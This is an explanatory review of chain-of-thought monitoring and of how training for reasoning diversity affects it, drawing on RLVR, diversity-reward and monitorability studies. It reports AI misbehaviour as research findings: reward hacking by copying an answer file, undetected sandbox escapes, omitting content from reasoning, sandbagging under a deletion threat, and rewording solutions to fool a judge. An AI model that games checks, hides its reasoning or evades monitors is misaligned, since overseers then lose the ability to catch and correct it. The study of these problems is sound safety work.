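# Does greater diversity of reasoning paths help or hinder chain-of-thought monitors?

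## What does a chain-of-thought monitor do, and why would diverse reasoning matter to it?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that an AI model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second system, usually another language model, that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test or sabotage software. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

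How well a monitor works depends partly on the reasoning it reads. A model might solve every problem of a given type in the same way, or it might have many ways of reaching the right answer. Some training methods are designed to increase this variety. It is an open question whether variety makes reasoning harder or easier to monitor, and most of the evidence is indirect.

### How a model comes to reason in writing

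A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

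In symbols, if x is the problem, z the trace and y the answer, RLVR raises the average of a reward r(x, y), which is 1 when the checker accepts y and 0 when it does not. The trace z does not appear in the reward. Two traces that lead to the same correct answer earn the same credit, however different they are. (In practice RLVR often narrows a model's outputs anyway, an effect that researchers call diversity collapse.)

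Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that the trace is worth reading because of this gap in the reward. Training rewards a model for making its answers look helpful and harmless. It doesn't directly reward the trace for looking that way, so the trace can contain things that the answer would leave out, including an intention to misbehave. Models caught cheating have written phrases such as "Let's hack". The position paper, published in July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, set the research programme that later work follows. It called for research to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing and why, and to find out what damages it. It also called for developers to publish the results and weigh them before they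 train or release a model.

The paper gives two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect that a trace will be informative. Necessity comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down as text and reading it again. A long enough calculation therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which acts as the model's working memory. Propensity is the tendency of models to write down reasoning that they could have done silently. It gives weaker assurance, since a model could stop doing this. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that necessity has a gap too, because it guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written down. The incriminating part may be short enough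 for the model to do silently.

### From a trace to an alarm

In the most common set-up, the monitor receives the task, the trace, instructions on what counts as misbehaviour and often the model's actions. It returns a score, such as a suspicion level from 0 to 100. If the score is above a threshold the operator chose in advance, it triggers an alarm, and the system can then block the response, substitute a safer action or pass the case to a human reviewer.

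Two rates describe the result. The detection rate is the share of misbehaving traces that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither means much alone: a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The score g-mean² combines them:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaving traces and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If false alarms rise to 30% while detection stays the same, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

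A fall in the score from 0.72 to 0.56 could equally come from a detection rate that drops to about 62% while false alarms stay at 10%, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether varied reasoning has caused needless alarms or concealed real misbehaviour. The score also ignores how rare misbehaviour is. If 10 traces in 10,000 are bad, a reviewer gets 8 real cases among roughly 1,000 alarms at the 10% false-alarm rate, and the same 8 among roughly 3,000 at 30%. How much the extra false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to discard a suspicious action and sample another from the model.

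A monitor can catch far more sabotage when it reads the chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra monitored for sabotage without writing any reasoning of its own. At a 1.5% false alarm rate, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw both the chain of thought and the actions, and 54% when it saw only the actions. The corresponding g-mean² scores were about 0.98 and 0.53.

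OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports similar results across a broader set of evaluations. Monitors that could read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, though it takes more computing power to run.

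### Where monitoring stands in late 2026

The outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring was fairly good as recently as March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at shaping their traces on request. This suggested that they would also be poor at hiding things in them. The outlook worsened with GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Davies and Bearman (2026) quote this in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, along with Google DeepMind's statement that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remains legible. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author and by then at OpenAI, wrote in a post reported by The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring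 "has no good substitute now". In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published the widest outside assessment on 2 December 2026. The report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, gives the main measurements.

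The result most directly relevant to the chain of thought is in mathematics without written working, where GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates that the limit is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This range is uncertain because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the estimate relies on ten imaginary harder ones, on which Astra is assumed to score zero. Even 15 minutes is much longer than the 3 minutes estimated for GPT-5.5, so the argument from necessity covers fewer cases. A model may no longer need to write out a scheme that would take a person ten minutes to think through.

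AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when told to, and the report has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

In the most weakly defended of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex operations. It read only actions, so the result isn't direct evidence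 about monitors that read reasoning. AISI judges that monitoring remains useful, above all where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

Davies and Bearman describe five linked conditions for monitoring to work: the model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model computed, the monitor must catch the harm, and the reasoning must add something beyond what the actions show. AISI's mathematics result threatens the first condition. Diversity mostly affects whether the monitor catches the harm, and to some extent whether people can read the reasoning. Diversity matters only while models still write enough for a monitor to read.

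### Four things that go by the name of diversity

Papers on reasoning use "diversity" to mean several properties that can vary independently. A small problem shows the differences. If ten people each shake hands once with every other person, how many handshakes are there?

Suppose 10 people each shake hands once with everyone else, and a model has to count the handshakes. It can multiply 10 people by 9 partners and halve the result, since this counts every handshake twice, to get 45. It can also imagine the people arriving one at a time. The second arrival shakes one hand, the third shakes two, and so on up to nine, and 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Or it can treat the people as the corners of a ten-sided figure and add its 10 sides and 35 diagonals, which also gives 45. A model that uses all three methods has path diversity, which means it correctly solves the same problem using a variety of strategies.

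Suppose instead that the model always halves, but writes "10 × 9 / 2" in one trace, a full sentence in another and a bulleted list in a third. This is surface diversity, where the wording and layout vary but the strategy stays the same.

Answer diversity is disagreement among the final answers, and it can occur without path diversity. If a model uses the same strategy in every sample but sometimes omits the halving step, it will answer 90 in some samples and 45 in others. The three correct solutions above show the reverse, since they reach the same answer by different paths.

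Data diversity is the variety of material in the training set. A developer might train a model only on handshake puzzles, or also on geometry and computer code. The broader training may make the model more flexible, but the model could still solve every handshake problem by the same halving method.

The model can also reach 45 by a fourth route: it finds a file that contains the expected answer, copies it, and adds a short derivation for show. An automatic checker that sees only the final answer accepts it. If a researcher measures path diversity as the number of distinct strategies among accepted answers, this cheating counts as one more path. Training that rewards diversity on this measure could in principle reward behaviour that a monitor is meant to catch.

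### Three ways to catch the cheat

Monitors would handle that copied answer in different ways. One that judges the meaning of a trace would flag the remark about the answer file because copying breaks the rules. Most chain-of-thought monitors work this way, and they are typically prompted language models that look at one trace at a time. In principle, unusual reasoning does not affect such a monitor's judgment, provided that the monitor can follow it.

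A monitor that measures distance does not need the rules. It converts each trace into a set of numbers, compares these with a reference collection of normal traces, and raises an alarm if the new trace is too far from them. Engineers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. If the collection holds only traces that halve, the copied answer will probably stand out, but so will the ten-sided figure, even though it is honest reasoning.

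Comparison uses several traces together. In multi-sample comparison, an investigator can draw twenty samples from one model on the handshake problem and look for those that disagree with the rest or reach the answer without working it out. Group comparison sets many runs of one model or task against many runs of another to find what is distinctive about each. If a new model mentions answer files in 5% of its runs and the old one never did, this comparison can reveal the difference even if nobody thought to search for it.

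Diverse reasoning could hinder all of these monitors. The monitor is often a weaker model than the one it watches, and on a hard problem it may struggle to tell an unfamiliar but honest step from one that conceals something. False alarms then become more frequent, and an operator who raises the threshold to reduce them misses some real cases. The operator of a distance-based monitor faces a similar tradeoff. They can leave unusual routes out of the reference collection and accept alarms on honest work, or add them and make a copied answer with a plausible derivation harder to detect, because the collection now contains more similar harmless examples. Comparing samples also works less well if each of the twenty takes its own route, because the cheating sample is no longer the only one that differs.

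The opposite view is that diverse reasoning helps a monitor. If all twenty samples follow one route, they may all share its flaw, and if all twenty copy the answer file, comparing them reveals nothing. When a model solves the problem honestly in some runs and copies in others, an investigator can compare the two sets of traces and see which step is missing. Agreement between samples is also stronger evidence that the answer is right when they take separate routes, since a mistake in halving is unlikely to recur in a count of sides and diagonals. And a monitor that has been tested or trained on many honest routes may be less likely to wrongly flag a new one. Most of these benefits require samples that differ in strategy, because twenty rewordings of the halving solution are hardly better evidence than one.

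## Does training for diversity change the strategy or only the wording?

Ordinary RLVR tends to make a model's reasoning less varied, and most diversity training is meant to slow this loss. Such training often keeps the texts more varied than ordinary RLVR does. There is much weaker evidence that it preserves a variety of strategies, which a monitor that compares samples needs.

### Why ordinary training narrows a model's routes

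Suppose a model multiplies and halves in 60% of its attempts at the handshake problem, adds up arrivals in 15%, counts sides and diagonals in 5%, and gets the answer wrong in the rest. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common RLVR algorithm, samples a small group of attempts from the current model, often eight, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

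Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. There is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that none of the eight attempts counts sides and diagonals, in which case the update has no example of that method to reinforce. Halving is almost certain to appear, so it becomes more likely, turns up more often in the next group and is reinforced again. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, which can keep narrowing the set of correct traces long after accuracy has stopped rising.

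In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split the effect into two biases and prove both in a simplified setting. Selection bias means a correct trace is more likely to gain probability if it was already likely. Reinforcement bias means the gain is proportional to the starting probability. Proportional gains alone would leave the mix of correct routes unchanged, with halving still 12 times as common as counting sides and diagonals, so the relative narrowing has to come from uneven sampling.

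Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, start from the ideal solution of RLVR with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

ideal probability of a trace ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / penalty strength)

Two correct traces earn the same reward, so ideal training would preserve the ratio between their probabilities. To test the effect of limited samples, the researchers simulated a model with 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct responses that were equally likely at the start. The probabilities of the two sets still diverged, generally by more when the groups of attempts were smaller. In a wider batch of 900 runs, 92.4% reached a point where one of the sets was expected to appear less than once per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200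 updates. The simulation doesn't include language, so it shows that chance alone can eliminate a valid route but doesn't measure how much chance contributes to the narrowing in real models.

### How accuracy can rise while the model solves fewer problems

Researchers usually detect diversity collapse with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

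pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. Take a test of two problems that a model solves 30% and 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%, and its pass@256 is above 99%, because 256 attempts are nearly always enough even for the harder problem. If training raises the first probability to 90% and reduces the other to zero, pass@1 jumps to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yuan and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The formula suggests why so much of the training does little for pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success probability is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵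 of 1. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model produces. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

Pass@k is only a loose guide to path diversity because it counts solved problems. A model that always counted each person's handshakes and halved the total would score perfectly on handshake puzzles with a single strategy.

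### What the remedies change

The most direct remedy is to add a diversity bonus to the reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DIVER, which has two versions of the bonus. The textual version compares each attempt with the others in its group using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, and gives a larger bonus for less overlap. The equation version rewards the share of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt. Only correct answers earn the bonus, because otherwise the model could collect it by making varied mistakes. DIVER raised accuracy on tests outside its training subject by 3.2 points over GRPO, and pass@32 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 6.7 points.

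*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DQO, which uses embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning. DQO rewards a group of responses for the volume their embeddings span, so two near-identical responses add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit this objective when the main reward checks only the final answer. A later method, *DSDR* (2026), gives correct answers a diversity bonus based on the average of their embedding distance and equation distance, and caps the bonus so that it cannot outweigh correctness. The bonus also gives GRPO a training signal when nearly every attempt is correct and the ordinary rewards barely differ.

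Gai and colleagues reward rarity instead of distance. Their method subtracts a multiple of the trace's log-probability under the starting model from the reward, again only for correct answers. An improbable strategy therefore raises the reward, but so does an ordinary strategy in improbable words, because the probability is computed from the exact text.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces reward maximisation with a target probability for every trace, proportional to the trace's probability under the starting model times an exponential of its reward. Training penalises the model for missing the target in either direction, so if halving appears more often than its target, the penalty makes it less likely even though the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks and substantially more diverse solutions. The target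 has the same form as the ideal solution above, so the main change is in how training approaches it. The target also keeps the starting model's preferences among correct traces, so a route that the starting model almost never used will stay rare.

Another option is to change the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The standard penalty, reverse KL divergence, averages over traces that the trained model produces, so it barely penalises the model for losing a route entirely. Forward KL averages over the starting model's traces, so it heavily penalises the trained model if it becomes very unlikely to produce one of them. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply forward KL, or a related symmetric penalty, to problems that the starting model already solves reliably. They drop the penalty on harder problems so that the model can explore. In their experiments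 on mathematics and database queries, models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Training with forward KL also produced several styles of solution, compared with one under reverse KL.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that no penalty of fixed strength works in every case. They prove that if one strategy earns enough more than the next best, relative to the strength of the penalty, the best solution still puts almost all its probability on that strategy. Their alternative is to specify the strategies in advance. Another model writes four possible methods for each problem, the trained model attempts all four, and an extra term in the objective holds back any method that is growing faster than the rest. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2026 to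 56.7%, against 43.3% for GRPO. GRPO stayed at 43.3% when given the four methods without the balancing term, so the balancing seems to matter. These accuracy figures do not show how many strategies survived.

Replay brings back solution routes that have become too rare to sample. Li, Galhotra and Cardie draw 128 solutions per problem from the starting model and store up to three correct ones that are far apart in embedding space. During training, they reuse a stored solution only if the current model assigns it a lower probability than the starting model did. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@1 to 41.2%, compared with 37.9% for GRPO, and recovered some of the lost variety in equations, wording and embeddings.

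The same experiments show that a high diversity score can mislead. One rival method, which adds an entropy bonus for correct answers, raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's equation-diversity score to 0.99 out of 1, but the model's accuracy fell from 20.9% to 5.3%. The model wrote a different set of equations on almost every attempt, and most attempts produced wrong answers.

### Counting strategies

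Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, provide the most direct test of whether diversity rewards preserve path diversity, which they call approach-level diversity. Under their definition, two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly
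- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

To test whether people could apply this definition, the researchers had 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees label 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Two annotators labeled each pair independently, and they agreed on 80% of pairs. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Guessing would give about 50%, since the question was yes-or-no. The boundary between strategies is unclear in some areas, so any count of strategies is imprecise there too.

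Common text measures often disagreed with the human labels, for two reasons. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their strategy, such as the restated question and the answer format, and this can hide the differences in strategy. Rewording can also make solutions with the same strategy look different. Small edits, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach score as less similar than solutions with different approaches. On larger sets of solutions, five common measures could usually distinguish sets with one strategy from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

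Lee and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort correct solutions by approach. Its labels matched the human labels 85% of the time, and on the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, they differed only twice. The sorted solutions give a score called coverage at 16, which is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct samples. For example, suppose that of 64 correct handshake solutions, 56 halve a double count, 6 add up the handshakes as each person arrives, and 2 count the sides and diagonals of a polygon. A random 16 of these will contain about 2.28 approaches on average.

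The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with GRPO, DQO and both versions of DIVER. The table shows accuracy on a set of olympiad problems and coverage on 150 other problems that have several known approaches.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Coverage at 16, one run | Coverage at 16, mean of three runs | Coverage at 16, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
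| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | – | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, textual | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 |

In every column, each trained model uses fewer strategies than the untrained one. Pass@32 still rose in every case, so it can improve even as strategies disappear.

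The ranking of the trained models is much less certain. In the single run, textual DIVER scored 1.519, well below GRPO's 1.786. Over three runs, however, their ranges overlap, and the second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave them nearly equal scores. These results suggest that diversity rewards failed to protect strategies, but they don't establish that the rewards destroyed more of them than GRPO did. At 7 billion parameters, DQO and both versions of DIVER scored between 1.508 and 1.573, below GRPO's 1.761 and the untrained model's 1.956, but these were also single runs.

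DIVER did increase the quantity it was paying for. To find out where the increase came from, Lee and colleagues split average textual distance into two parts:

textual diversity = s × (distance within an approach) + (1 − s) × (distance between approaches)

where s is the share of solution pairs that use the same approach. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from greater distance between solutions with the same approach. Equation diversity followed a similar pattern. In terms of the handshake problem, the model was mostly finding new ways to write down the halving method.

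### Paying a judge to recognise new strategies

Lee and colleagues used a smaller judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to sort each group of correct attempts by approach during training, and based the bonus on the result. In one version, each attempt received a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts in the group that used the same approach, counting that attempt. Eight attempts would receive a total of about 2.8 if they all used one approach, and about 5.7 if they were split evenly among four.

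All three versions of the reward failed. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, measured coverage between 1.426 and 1.499, lower than the 1.786 for plain GRPO. The Qwen judge, which determined the bonus during training, scored the same models between 1.657 and 1.786. Before training, GPT-5.2 scored variety higher than Qwen did, but this order reversed within the first few steps. Under the 1/√n reward, coverage eventually fell by 18% according to Qwen and by 38% according to GPT-5.2.

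A model can earn this bonus by finding a different strategy or by rewording the old one so that the judge mistakes it for a different one. Rewording is evidently easier to learn. A judge that agrees with human labels on ordinary solutions may therefore become inaccurate once a model trains against it. The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge might be harder to fool. Even so, checking whether such training has worked requires a judge that the model has not trained against.

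### Why entropy is a poor guide

Many RLVR methods try to preserve variety by keeping entropy high. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged across a trace. A model that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" on every line has higher token entropy than one that always uses the same word, even if both follow the same proof.

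Sequence entropy covers whole traces:

sequence entropy = −Σ π(o) log π(o)

where π(o) is the probability of trace o and the sum runs over every trace the model could write. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, point out that nearly all of those traces are wrong. A bonus for sequence entropy therefore encourages the model to spread probability over mistakes. Suppose there are a million wrong traces for every correct one and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. By their formula, a model that perfectly optimised reward plus bonus would be wrong about 98% of the time. Real training never gets near that optimum, but the pressure is in that direction.

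Their alternative, effective entropy, counts only the traces that the checker accepts:

effective entropy = −Σ r(o) π(o) log π(o)

where r(o) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding this term to GRPO raises the probability of correct traces, with a stronger push for less likely ones, and gives no encouragement to wrong answers.

Effective entropy still reflects accuracy as well as variety, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that spreads a 20% chance of success evenly over four correct traces scores 0.60 (using natural logarithms). A model that spreads an 80% chance evenly over two scores 0.73, despite having half as many correct traces. The measure also counts every rewording as a separate trace, so it cannot distinguish surface diversity from path diversity.

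For that reason, Fu and colleagues counted strategies separately. They took 441 problems that both GRPO and their own method, effective entropy, could solve at least eight times in 32 attempts, and grouped eight correct traces from each model by embedding. To set the distance at which two traces count as different strategies, they used some of the 600 pairs of traces that two mathematical annotators had labelled. The average number of strategies per problem rose from 2.31 with GRPO to 2.68 with effective entropy, and the share of the most common strategy fell from 68% to 61%.

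This is the best evidence here that changing the training objective can leave a model with more strategies than GRPO does. It doesn't show that the model kept all its original strategies, because the untrained model's strategies weren't counted. Some of the gain could also be differences in wording, because rewording easily shifts embeddings, although the grouping agreed well with human labels on held-out pairs. The totals are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' coverage scores, which come from different models, problems and rules for separating strategies.

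Both counts come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, working on mathematics. Some of the accuracy results extend to 32 billion parameters, or to code and science, but without strategy counts. Lee and colleagues had to limit their comparison to problems that every version of the 3B model could solve at least 16 times, which leaves out the hardest ones. A frontier model working as a software agent has far more ways to approach a task, and training may affect that variety differently.

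### What a monitor gets from a "diverse" model

None of these experiments included a monitor, so the consequences for monitoring are inferences. A training run described as diverse may give a monitor more unfamiliar wording but no additional strategies to compare. This is close to the worst combination for a distance-based monitor, because honest traces move away from its reference collection even when the model still solves the problem by halving.

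An investigator who compares several samples and judges their independence by textual or embedding distance may mistake rewordings for different strategies and trust their agreement too much. Sorting the traces by strategy first would help, provided the judge that sorts them did not also supply the training reward.

Limiting the bonus to correct answers keeps out varied mistakes but not varied cheating. The answer copied from a file would still qualify, and an unusual derivation would raise its bonus. (Whether rewards on the reasoning text also make that text less honest is a separate question.)

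An investigator may not need a specially trained model to get different strategies. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues prompted models to follow particular approaches and kept the total number of samples fixed. With 16 samples from GPT-4o-mini, the majority answer was correct 65.2% of the time when all samples used one approach and 71.6% when they covered four. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure rose from 45.0% to 57.4%. Honest errors, at least, seem less likely to coincide when strategies differ. But if a prompt assigns the strategy, the investigator cannot see which one the model would have chosen by itself, which may be what they want to know.

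## Are models that reason more narrowly easier to monitor?

The main evidence that narrow reasoning helps a monitor comes from Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small models with ordinary RLVR and scored the monitorability of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints with more predictable output usually scored higher. The result concerns single-trace monitors, and predictable output does not necessarily mean that a model uses few strategies.

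### How the experiment worked

The two models were Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. Both could already write long chains of thought. Xiong and colleagues trained them with GRPO for 800 steps, sampling 16 attempts per problem and limiting each response to 4,096 tokens. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for the right format, but did not reward diversity or ease of monitoring.

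The training data came from four sources: 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science questions and 5,000 instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks that the response obeys requirements stated in the prompt. Some models trained on a single source, some on all four and some on everything except instruction following. In another set of runs, models trained for 600 steps on the first three sources together and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone.

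In most of the tests, the model answered each question several times as written and several times with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, another looked like leaked grading code, and a third was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. Of the two other tests, one checked whether the model sided with the user's opinion in a moral dispute, and the other checked whether it failed questions on purpose after a warning that showing dangerous knowledge would get it deleted.

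The monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read the question, hint, trace and answer, then judged whether the hint had meaningfully influenced the model. Its prompt instructed it to look for an explicit mention. A second monitor's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.98, depending on the task.

A model can give the hinted answer by chance, so Xiong and colleagues adjust the detection rate in g-mean² to account for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint explains only 60 of those 80 percentage points, or three-quarters, so the monitor needs to flag only three-quarters of the responses that give the hinted answer to get a full score. If it flags 60% of them, its adjusted detection rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

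A false alarm in these tests means that the monitor concludes a hint influenced the answer when none did. An honest but unfamiliar derivation gives the monitor little reason to make that mistake. The tests therefore barely measure one of the main ways path diversity might hinder a monitor, which is by causing false alarms on honest reasoning.

### Lower entropy, higher scores

Scores typically rose quickly and then levelled off or slipped. In the table, the early gain is the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late gain is the change from that peak by step 800. Both are averages over the two models on science, code and two general-knowledge tests. The last two columns give the highest average g-mean² each model reached, where Xiong and colleagues report it.

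| Training data | Early gain | Late gain | Peak, 4B model | Peak, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 | – | – |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mixture without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Mixture first, then instruction following | – | – | 0.639 | 0.566 |

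Monitorability did not improve in every case. Training the 4B model on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and a good deal on code and on the deliberate-failure test. The gains that did occur were not simply the result of a more capable model, since the correlation between task performance and monitorability was positive on some tests and negative on others.

Xiong and colleagues then measured the average token entropy of each checkpoint's responses to the questions without hints. On most tests, checkpoints with lower entropy tended to have a higher g-mean². The correlation was about −0.82 for the 1.5B model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a linear fit would account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the checkpoints' scores. The researchers suggest that part of the gain may come from the model settling on fewer valid reasoning patterns, which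 are easier to monitor.

Fewer reasoning patterns would not obviously make this monitor's task easier, because it reads one trace at a time and cannot compare a strange trace with ordinary ones. Narrowing would have to help in some other way, for instance if the remaining patterns happened to be those with the most explicit reasons.

Two further experiments on the 1.5B model, each with 400 steps of mathematics training, fit the same idea. The first varied the difficulty of the training problems. Training on easy problems, which a model solved in at least 8 of 16 attempts, gave an average g-mean² of 0.39. Training on hard problems, solved in 1 to 8 attempts, gave 0.21. On mathematics tests, the score was 0.45 after training on easy problems and 0.06 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model found too few correct answers to the hard problems for training to sharpen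 its output. But the model trained on hard problems was also markedly less capable, which could have affected the score in other ways.

The second experiment varied the maximum response length during training. Raising it from 4,096 to 6,144 and then 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. The researchers think that longer limits encourage diffuse or repetitive reasoning. But repetition is not a sign of many strategies, since a model can halve the number of handshakes, doubt the result and redo the same step five times.

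This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, but OpenAI varied how long a model reasons in use, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the limit in training and tested every model with the same 8,192-token limit. Keeping traces short in training does not always help, however. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with a penalty on long reasoning. A language-model judge rated how complete and readable its traces were on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A cap on length may cut rambling, but steady pressure to be brief can also remove steps that a monitor needs.

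Difficulty also mattered at test time. The same models scored lower on large logic puzzles than on small ones, and lower on graduate-level science than on college-level science. A model that cannot solve a puzzle can take the hinted answer without writing much. The argument from necessity might otherwise predict higher scores on harder problems, because they require more written working when there is no hint.

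### Why varied training data can go with narrow reasoning

Some of the highest scores came from the most varied training data, which is compatible with the idea that narrow reasoning helps. Mixing subjects increases data diversity, but the model may still settle on one strategy for each kind of problem, so path diversity can fall at the same time.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from variety. The full mixture contained 18,600 problems. If each training step used 128 of them, 800 steps would go through the mixture about 5.5 times, compared with about 20 times for a set of 5,000. Heavy repetition is one cause of narrower solutions, so the mixed-data model could have kept more routes per problem than the others, but Xiong and colleagues did not count the routes.

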